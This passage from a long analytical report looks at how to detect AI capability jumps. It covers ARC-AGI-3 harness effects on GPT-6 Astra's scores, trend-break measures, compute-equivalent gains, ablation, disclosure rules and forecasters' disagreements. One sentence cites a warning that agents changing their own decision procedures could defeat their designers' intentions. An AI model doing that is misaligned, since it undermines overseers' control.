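Whether it matters that an ability comes from a tool rather than the model depends on the job. An accountant can rely on a spreadsheet and still be an accountant. But an ability that depends on a tool disappears when the tool is missing or doesn't fit the problem, and human-level work includes many problems that nobody has built a tool for. This is partly why tools that a system builds itself are more impressive than ones it is given.

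### One model, two harnesses, two scores

The question became harder to answer on 3 September 2026, when ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, published two scores for the same model. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. A player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it. Players score higher if they use fewer actions relative to human players.

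On a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
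| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Neither harness gave the model a calculator or a way to run code, but they differed in what it could still use from earlier in the game. The Standard harness let it carry forward visible notes of its own choosing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had described how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter preserved the reasoning between actions, in a form that outsiders couldn't read, and compacted the history when it got long.

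Suppose the model works out on move 20 that a door opens only while a guard faces away. With the Standard harness, it has to write this in its notes or risk having to work it out again, while the Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning available. On games that Astra solved both ways at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Keeping the reasoning available probably explains much of this difference.

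#### How ARC Prize and OpenAI read the scores

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with the harness used. The foundation called Astra a "step-function change" but did not claim it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

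OpenAI had already argued in July that a generic harness can understate a model's abilities. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task and sells them in products that preserve it. At Astra's launch, the company said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and published a table listing Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. It noted in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness.

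OpenAI's setup is the better guide to what a customer would get, but it can't show how much better Astra is than Sol unless Sol gets the same advantages.

#### Why the improvement has no single home

The headline scores of Sol and Astra differ by 92.1 points. Changing the model while keeping the Standard harness adds 54.9 points, and then changing the harness adds the other 37.2.

The split is different if the harness changes first. OpenAI changed Sol's harness in July, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 25 points. If Sol would gain as much on the unpublished games, the harness accounts for 25 points of the headline difference and the model for about 67. Neither split is the correct one, because preserved reasoning helps a model more when it reasons well, so part of the improvement comes from combining the new harness with the better model.

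At the no-reasoning setting, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, against 35.2% with the Standard harness. If the model did little private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from its better handling of the game's history. ARC Prize has not published separate scores for the two features.

Reported scores for Claude Opus 5 also vary with the harness. It scored 30.2% with the Standard harness, but TNW reports that it cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. Both are developers' results for their own products, and they are comparable with the official score only if they come from the same games. If the results hold up, a near-perfect score doesn't distinguish Astra from a model that did half as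 well on the Standard test.

Adding software around the model doesn't reliably improve its score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry that scored highest with all its extra software switched off.

Under the CoALA rule, preserved reasoning is part of the agent because OpenAI trains the model to rely on it and other people can't edit it. On that view, the ability to solve these games belongs to the assembled agent. So a sudden rise in an agent's score could come from new weights, a new harness or a changed setting, and an observer who knows only the model's name can't tell which.

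### What the arrival of tool use predicted

Tool use, an architectural sign, was clearly present by early 2023, but human-level AI did not follow within a year or two. The first tools brought large gains on narrow tests, such as arithmetic, while agents as a whole remained fragile. Broader improvement came over the following years, alongside reinforcement learning, longer contexts and better harnesses, so it is hard to say how much of it tools caused.

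The arrival of tool use was a useful guide to the direction of progress. In experiments by Schick and colleagues, larger models solved more problems without tools, but they also used tools better, so the benefit of having tools stayed large. This suggested that tools would remain useful as models improved, which has proved right.

Success with tools in one setting has been a poor predictor of success in others. Astra cleared almost every ARC-AGI-3 game with the right harness, but TNW reports that at launch it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability, the same as Sol. The index may have been too easy to show a difference between the two, since Artificial Analysis released a harder version the next day. Even so, a 55-point jump on ARC-AGI-3 came with no visible change on the index.

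A system that improves its own way of working would now be a more informative sign than another system that can call a search engine. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that learned new procedures for making decisions or for learning, and they warned that such changes could break an agent or defeat its designers' intentions. Astra's game tools don't meet this standard, because Astra built a new set for each game. A stronger sign would be an agent that built tools that also made it better at unrelated work, while its weights stayed fixed.

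## Measuring whether a new design has moved the trend

GPT-6 Astra's 55-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 was a capability jump only if it exceeded what the earlier trend would have produced. Determining whether a new design caused the gain requires different evidence.

### Years of progress at once

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump in years. It extends the old trend to the date of the new result and works out how much longer the trend would have needed to get that far:

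size of jump = (new result − result expected by that date) / old progress per year

Suppose the record is 50 points and has been rising by 2 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 52 next year. If a new system scores 70 that year, it is 18 points ahead of the trend, or nine years of progress at the old rate.

AI Impacts looked for such jumps, which it calls discontinuities, in 37 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five that brought between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best guess at the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for this to mean much. The first nuclear weapons are among the ten that clearly exceeded a century. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half as effective as TNT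 to twice as effective, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but this can't be used as a base rate for AI because the researchers began by searching for likely examples. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, who apparently worked on the study, agrees that it gave no evidence about how common such jumps are overall. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies on that essay's own list. The essay rated nearly all eight as plausible big jumps, but AI Impacts found a discontinuity in only three. A technology's reputation as revolutionary is apparently a poor guide to whether it broke a trend.

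Some of the historical jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none had the range to cross the ocean, so none of that progress counted towards the record for crossing it. Grace thinks an observer who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles. Similarly, an AI system's memory could become slightly more reliable every month and then produce a sudden rise in scores on a test that counts only finished projects.

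The choice of measure matters too. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was an enormous advance for a short message, but a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

### One model, five baselines

The Epoch Capabilities Index is convenient for trying the measure on AI because it puts models from different years on one scale. It jointly estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models, so a model can earn a high score from hard tests without taking the easy ones. The scale is fixed at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

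OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record had been rising by 3.0 points a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. After another 84 days, o1-preview scored 135.8, which was 5.8 points higher. The old trend would have added 0.7 points in that time, so o1-preview was 5.1 points ahead of the trend, or about 1.7 years of progress at the old rate.

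The answer changes a lot with the baseline. An older edition of the index, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives slightly different scores for the same models and goes back further. The table applies the formula to both editions.

| Baseline for the old trend | Points a year | o1-preview's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer edition | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
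| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older edition | 3.3 | 1.4 years |
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older edition | 5.0 | 0.8 years |
| GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, older edition | 5.4 | 0.2 years |
| Line through the record non-reasoning models, newer edition | 6.4 | 0.5 years |

Starting from GPT-4 makes the old trend look slow because GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time. According to Epoch AI, it led the index for roughly a year, and no model since has led for a third as long. Starting from GPT-3.5, a year earlier, includes the large step up to GPT-4 and halves the lead.

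The lowest figure, 0.2 years, depends on the date given to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The older edition lists the model once, at 132.3, and dates it to May 2024. The newer edition lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, and the September version came out after o1-preview. If the newer dates are right, the Gemini baseline is a mistake. The last row is more defensible, but it relies on models released up to February 2025, so nobody could have drawn that trend line when o1-preview appeared.

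AI Impacts met the same problem with the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But the growth in warship size had been accelerating, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that accounts for this.

Errors in the scores also matter, especially when the old trend is slow. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score were 129, the old trend would have been only 0.8 points a year, and o1-preview would have been about seven years ahead of it.

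The points on the index may also not be equal steps. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. Dividing a gap by points per year assumes that the steps are equal, so the order of the models is more reliable than the estimated number of years between them.

On any of these baselines, o1-preview's lead falls far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. That threshold suits ships and bridges better than an index that covers only a few years. A lead of 1.7 years would matter a great deal to someone planning for AI, while a lead of 0.2 years might only mean that a release came early.

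### A jump followed by a faster climb

Counting years of progress measures a one-time jump, so it would miss a design that left today's score unchanged but sped up progress in every later year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for both kinds of change. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to early data, including straight lines and several accelerating curves, and checked how well each predicted later results.

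Three of the four measures had accelerated: the index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of task that models can complete. For these three, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The exception was WeirdML, a set of programming problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Progress there continued at its old pace, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so progress in writing or management may not have sped up similarly.

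According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the index rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. The two fitted lines are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview came out. Over the next two years, the faster rise widened that gap by nearly 16 points. Measuring only the initial 4.7-point step would therefore have missed most of the change.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the break on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Reasoning models could still explain the acceleration, even though they were not yet available in April, because the analysis required the old and new lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden step. If the two newer lines are extended backwards, they cross in about February 2024. A step in September can therefore appear as a change in slope that spring.

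The break still doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI points out that reasoning models arrived along with more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. None of these is a new component, so the best-documented break in the recent trend doesn't clearly support watching for new components.

### How long a break takes to confirm

Even o1-preview's score was not clearly outside the old trend. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models gives a 90% range of 127.3 to 137.7 for the day o1-preview was released, and o1-preview scored 135.8. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, well above that range. With hindsight, the evidence that the trend had moved became fairly strong after three months.

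Without the initial jump, the change would have taken longer to show. If only the pace had risen, from 6.4 to 14.2 points a year, the new line would have pulled away from the old one by 7.8 points a year. The top of the range was about 5 points above the old line, so a typical new record would have taken about eight months to exceed the range. Epoch AI's first analysis used data up to December 2025, about 20 months after the break it estimated.

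An observer who accepts weaker evidence can get an earlier warning, but will also get more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes its method for automatically detecting accelerations as "fairly *ad hoc*" and reports a high rate of false positives on artificial data. If a test gave a false alarm in 10% of quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years without any acceleration would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, adds that the method looks for one sharp break and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

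The second half of 2026 shows how easily recent data can mislead. From June to mid-August, no release in Epoch AI's table beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5, and by 13 August the trend line was 2 points above the record, which could reasonably have suggested a slowdown. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The trend line had predicted about 168 for early November, with a 90% range that had an upper limit of about 174.

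Until Fable 5.2, a steady rise since September 2024 described the records well. At 14 points a year, a lead of 6 points is about five months of progress, which could be the start of another acceleration. But even if the old trend continued, about one new record in 20 would land above the top of the range, so a single result at its edge is weak evidence.

### Where METR's tasks run out

METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, which is easier to interpret than an index. The evaluators estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon, read from the same curve, is always shorter because it requires greater reliability. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

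Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that growth in these horizons also sped up by about 40% from October 2024. The estimates were already rough then. Epoch AI's copy of the data gives OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, a horizon of 91 minutes, with a range of 46 to 163 minutes. If horizons were doubling every six months, that range would cover about 11 months of progress.

More fundamentally, METR needs tasks that leading models often fail, and by 2026 it was running out of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a January update raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, nearly all in software engineering. If a model solved 16 of 31 such tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. Globaia reports that the horizon reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

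METR's task suite can't reliably measure the difference between models that solve nearly all of it, which is a serious limit for anyone watching for a jump. If one model could work reliably for 20 hours and the next for 200, both would solve nearly everything in the suite, and METR could only say with confidence that both were beyond its range. A flat reading near the top is therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed. METR would need much longer tasks to measure the difference, and people would have to spend weeks on them to provide human completion times for comparison.

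### How much training a change is worth

A break in a trend doesn't show what caused it, so researchers also measure individual improvements. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute an unimproved model would need for the same score / training compute of the improved model

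Suppose ordinary models score 40% on a test after one unit of training compute, 50% after 10 units and 60% after 100. A model trained with one unit scores 47% when it can run code. An ordinary model would need 10^0.7, or about 5 units, to reach 47%, so the ability to run code has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced this measure to compare improvements that developers add after the main training. They reviewed published results in five groups:

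- Tool use, such as training a model to browse the web.
- Prompting methods, such as asking for the working before the answer.
- Scaffolding, which is software that breaks up a task and runs the model repeatedly. It is part of what is now usually called a harness.
- Solution selection, in which a system produces several answers and picks one.
- Data generation, in which a model helps to produce examples for further training.

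Most of the improvements were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than 20-fold. When an improvement involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a developer quadruples its training compute every year, a fivefold gain equals about 1.2 years of growth and a 20-fold gain about 2.2 years. By this measure, a fairly cheap addition to an existing model can be as large a step as o1-preview was against the least favourable reasonable baseline, and sometimes larger.

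The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. In the example, running code raised the score by 7 percentage points, and ten times the training raises it by 10. On a test where ten times the training raises the score by 20 points, the same 7 points would equal the effect of only 2.2 times the training. If ten times the training raised the score by just one point, the gain would be ten million times. A huge figure may therefore mean that training alone barely helps with that test, rather than that the improvement is remarkable.

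Toolformer, a model that learned to call a calculator and other programs, shows the same problem with real results. It was built on GPT-J, and GPT-3 took roughly 20 times as much compute to train as GPT-J did. With its tools on, Toolformer easily beat GPT-3 at arithmetic, which suggests the tools were equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. It clearly lost to GPT-3 on general knowledge, which suggests the same tools were equivalent to less than a 20-fold increase there, so no single figure describes the gain from tools.

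The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so it can miss the extra compute that solution selection uses at run time. A system that writes 100 answers and chooses the best needs no extra training, but it takes about 100 times as much compute to run. The measure also fails when more training would never supply the missing ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. If no amount of training would change that, a design that added even a modest ability to store them would have an infinite gain on such a test.

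Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's experiments and couldn't hold everything else equal, so their figures are more useful as rough estimates of size than as a ranking.

### Taking the new part out

Ablation is a more direct way to find out whether a part caused an improvement. Researchers run the same system with and without that part and compare the scores.

Removing only one part at a time can be misleading. Suppose an agent with a notes file and a retrieval system scores 70. It scores 68 without the notes and 69 without retrieval, because each makes up for the loss of the other, so they seem to contribute only 2 points and 1 point. If the agent scores 45 with neither, the two forms of memory together contribute 25 points. A proper ablation would test all four versions.

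Gundlach and colleagues used ablation to trace the sources of progress in training methods. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The changes they tested on small transformers accounted for less than a tenfold improvement. To check whether the changes worked much better together, they compared the combined effect with the product of the separate effects, but a large gap with the earlier estimate remained.

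Transformers' widening advantage over LSTMs, an older kind of network, accounted for much of the gap. Most later changes to the transformer showed little sign of helping more as networks grew. If the pattern holds in much larger networks, the larger effect brings the improvement the researchers can explain to 6,930-fold, mostly from the move to transformers.

A simplified example shows how an advantage can grow like this. Suppose each design's error falls as training compute, C, increases:

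error of old design = C^(−0.05)

error of new design = C^(−0.06)

The old design needs compute of C^1.2 to match the new design at compute C, because (C^1.2)^(−0.05) = C^(−0.06). The new design's compute-equivalent gain is therefore C^1.2 / C, or C^0.2.

| Training compute, C | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 16 |
| 10 billion | 100 |

A researcher using 100 units would see a useful improvement, perhaps not obviously better than several others. A company using 10 billion units would get a hundredfold gain from the same design. The small experiment accurately measures the gain at its own scale, but it misses the jump, which appears only at larger scales.

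Training at several sizes lets a researcher see whether the advantage is growing. Gains of 2, 2.5 and 3 across three small runs would be more exciting than gains of 4, 4 and 4. But extrapolating such a pattern to runs a hundred million times larger is risky, since a design may become unstable or lose its advantage at that scale.

A growing advantage can come from a change in training, even if the network's design stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues also analysed a change in how developers divide their compute between larger networks and more training text. The rule DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022 uses relatively more text than OpenAI's 2020 rule, and the benefit of switching depends on the size of the training run.

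These experiments measured how well networks predict text, which is a suitable test for a change like the transformer. The same test would detect little of the benefit of persistent memory, which appears over weeks of use.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can rarely run an ablation on a leading model, because they would need its weights or at least a way to switch off the new part. ARC Prize's comparison of two harnesses came close, but the harnesses differed in two features. If Astra has loops, only OpenAI could remove them and retrain the model.

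Companies usually publish a system card with each new model. It contains test results and safety checks but often very little about the design.

Price and speed are indirect clues. Extra passes through the same layers mean more computation for every token, so on the same chips the model should generate text more slowly or cost more to run. A fall in the price of very long inputs might mean that a company has found a cheaper way to handle the context window. But the price can also fall because the company has cut its profit margin, used smaller networks or bought faster chips. Bogaart and colleagues point out that chips can improve much more at running models than their raw speed suggests, which could easily hide the effect of doubling a model's depth.

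Behaviour is usually a better clue because an observer can design the test, for example by deleting an agent's notes or not letting it write out its reasoning. These tests can show that a system has a new ability without showing how it works.

thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, had improved over time, and suggested using it to track the pace of progress. Perplexity would be more useful alongside the compute used for each model, because outsiders could then estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

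OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI wants the law to require every AI laboratory to report such figures. They could show that development is speeding up, but they don't describe the agents' architecture.

METR has examined Anthropic more closely, using scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed the explanation for the speedup from the public version of the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up as well.

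That report shows that the pace has changed but not whether a new design caused the change. Globaia adds that METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was higher than the one in the company's system card, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. A trend based only on public releases lags the trend inside the company.

Even with inside access, a developer's measurements can be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from automated AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Some of that evidence came from a survey of staff about their use of the model, and METR objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic framed the questions.

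The EU's AI Act requires more detail about architecture, but doesn't require companies to publish it. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model's architecture, number of weights, main design choices and the reasons for them, training methods, and the compute used. For the most powerful models, the company must also explain, where relevant, how the system's software components fit together, which could cover parts of a harness.

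The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask for these documents, and must keep trade secrets confidential. Businesses that build the model into their own products receive a shorter version, which includes the architecture and number of weights but needn't reveal trade secrets. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data. (Many open models are exempt from the first two duties, but their weights are public anyway.)

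An official at the AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI whether Astra repeats its layers, while an independent forecaster has to infer this from the model's speed and behaviour. Even the official might learn of a new design late, because the duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, and a company could use a model internally for months before releasing it.

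## Why researchers disagree about which signs are informative

Researchers who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether a new part matters, because they have different ideas about what today's systems lack. Some think language models are the wrong kind of system. Others think the models lack one important part, and still others think more training will supply whatever is missing. Some forecasters would rather track what AI systems achieve than guess which parts they need.

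### A different kind of system

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and that somebody will eventually find. If he is right that human-level AI won't come from language models, then a language model with a better memory is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

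Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning method. The plan for building a brain fits in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed it only slightly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. A person can also learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, without any change to the brain's design.

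Byrnes expects little warning because of how such a system would learn. Language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but, in his view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at Go. For most of that process it would be worse than a chatbot, so few people would care about it. But a method that could reach human understanding without copying it should be able to go further with very little change.

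Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field) would take between zero and 30 person-years of work. On his reading, *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years. He thinks the transition would last two years at most, and that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. He expects the early signs to look dull, and compares them to probabilistic programming, a niche technique that wins on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic users.

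In a reply below the essay, a critic argues that a weaker, less efficient version would come first. Developers would run it on large clusters, combine it with language models, and give it human text to imitate, all of which would make it useful earlier. The critic expects a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic estimates that even AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

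The point about wasteful early versions is good, since engineers usually get something to work before they make it efficient. The figure for computation is less reassuring, because if the first success ran on ten chips, 300 times as many would be 3,000, and large AI companies already have far more than that.

Byrnes says he would be wrong if a language model wrote a business plan, founded a company and grew it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He predicts that language models will never do this, whatever tools or extra training they get. The test is clear but very demanding, and language models could cause a capability jump long before they passed it.

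#### Marcus and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to keep neural networks but combine them with other methods. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he asked whether the field was approaching a limit, though he didn't expect deep learning to disappear. His main complaints, given in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, were that neural networks had no good way to represent causal links, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to draw logical conclusions. He also expected them to struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling".

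A symbolic program stores explicit statements and applies rules to them. For example, it can apply the rule that two people with the same parents are siblings to any two names, including names that were never in its data. A neural network has to learn the relation from examples, and may make mistakes on cases unlike those examples.

Recent results on planning puzzles are some evidence against Marcus's view. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many puzzles with random names as with normal ones. But the strongest agents write and run ordinary programs, which are symbolic, so his supporters can fairly claim that tool use is the combination of neural networks and symbolic methods he asked for. The evidence against him would be clear only if a language model without tools reliably applied newly invented rules, even in problems much longer than any it was trained on.

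#### How long a new design might take

People sometimes conclude that if AI needs a new design, human level must be far away. Astral Codex Ten disputes this with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait which has lasted some number of years will probably last about as long again. Its estimates fit the formula

chance of a new design within r years = r / (T + r)

where T is the number of years since the last design of similar importance. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important successor is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Astral Codex Ten dates to 2010, the chance is about 24% within five years.

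These figures depend heavily on what counts as a new design. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks ends with written reasoning in 2024. Measured from that date, the formula gives a 50% chance within two years. Byrnes suggests 5 to 25 years for a brain-like system but says nobody knows. One reason to expect faster discovery than in the past is that training is getting cheaper. On one rough estimate from 2025, a training run that used as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and the price should fall to about $30,000 within five years. Many small teams could then afford to try unusual designs at that size.

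### One missing part

Patel thinks today's systems are close to human level in many ways but can't learn on the job. GPT-5's profile fits this view, since its only zero is for memory storage. If this one gap limits many kinds of work, filling it could help with all of them at once, so a general system that learned from its users would be a strong sign of a jump toward human-level AI.

People who look for gaps in current AI systems rarely name only one. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarises a 2025 expert report that lists continual learning, long-term planning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Some of these might be the same problem. For example, a system that learned from its failed plans might become a better planner. But if they are separate, the first system with good continual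 learning will soon reach another obstacle.

Patel expects a broken early version to come first, so an observer who treated the first release as the sign would call the jump too early.

If a system passed a strict test of learning on the job but still couldn't do most office work, that would be strong evidence against this view. So would a system that held an office job for a year with fixed weights and no persistent memory. If a system with fixed weights succeeded by keeping good notes, the result would be harder to interpret. It would suggest that memory was the missing part, but that online learning was not the only way to supply it.

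### More scale and better training

Lambert expects existing systems to gain the missing abilities as developers scale them up. The best evidence is that this has already happened often. Training for reasoning made language models far better at planning puzzles, and Claude Opus 5.5 began to learn from practice at a board game. Neither improvement appears to have involved a new architectural component.

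Comparisons between network designs give some support to the view that progress now depends more on data and computation than on design. Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, roughly match it without clearly beating it. But they also learn mainly by predicting human text, so all these networks could share a limit that comes from that method. A brain-like learner might not have that limit, and comparing these networks can't show whether the limit exists.

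Reasoning models weaken the claim that language models can't go beyond the human examples they learn from, because reasoning models also learn from whether their own answers are correct. It is less clear how this kind of training would teach a model to run a business, where no software can check the answer.

Confidence in scaling should fall if developers keep increasing training but an important ability does not improve, especially if a new architectural component then improves it immediately. Memory storage looked like such a case in 2025, but better note-taking in 2026 makes that example less convincing.

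### Results instead of parts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, tracks what AI can do more than how it works. Its markers include the length of programming tasks that AI systems complete, how much AI speeds up coding and research inside AI companies, and those companies' revenue.

*AI 2027* expresses the research speed-up as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much research progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without it. The multiplier measures what the forecasters care about more directly than a test score does, because they expect faster AI research to produce still better AI.

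Progress can show up in results whatever caused it. Epoch AI's index showed the faster progress that came with reasoning models, even though those models had no obvious new architectural component. Revenue is also hard to fake for long, but it can rise because a company finds more customers for the same model.

Each marker has a weakness. METR's task suite can't distinguish well between the strongest models, and outsiders have to trust a company's own account of its research speed. Byrnes's scenario is a more serious problem. If a brain-like system went from obscurity to superintelligence in a few months, that would be the clearest evidence against relying on results, because the system might never have earned revenue or taken a public test.

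The two approaches can work together. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a new architecture a decisive role in their scenario, so they evidently think parts matter, but results may be easier for them to see.

### Whether any sign will bring agreement

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign would produce general agreement in advance. He described a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

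Yudkowsky argued that people look to others to decide whether a reaction would seem foolish. A fire alarm helps because everybody hears it and knows that leaving is acceptable. He accepted that AI might produce many warning signs, but thought people would always be able to dispute what they meant.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that the fire alarm was a poor model for public discussion of AI. People have responded to other large risks as evidence built up, without one moment when everybody agreed. Fear of looking foolish also varies in degree, and smaller events, such as a respected person speaking up, can reduce it.

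Their claims are partly compatible. Yudkowsky could be right that no single advance will settle the argument, and Grace could still be right that enough people will act without such an advance. The reaction to GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 fits Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well, since people immediately began to argue about the harness. An advance that led most prominent sceptics and enthusiasts to give similar forecasts would count against his prediction.

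For an individual forecaster, agreement isn't necessary. A sign can be strong evidence even if half the field dismisses it.

### Eight limitations, six years later

The 40 limitations that Cremer collected in 2019 and early 2020 allow a rough test of these views, because experts named them before anyone knew which would last. The table covers eight of them, with definitions shortened from Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020). The verdicts are judgements based on test results from 2025 and 2026.

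| Limitation | Overcome by late 2026? | Did it take a new architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar: building and analysing correct sentences | Yes | No, larger transformers and more text |
| Reading comprehension: following stories, themes and characters in long texts | Largely; GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing | No, though longer context windows helped |
| Mathematical reasoning: finding proofs and following deductions | Largely; GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics | No, mainly training for reasoning |
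| Variable binding: attaching symbols to what a system has learned, so it can reuse them | Largely, judging by puzzles with random names | None that developers have disclosed |
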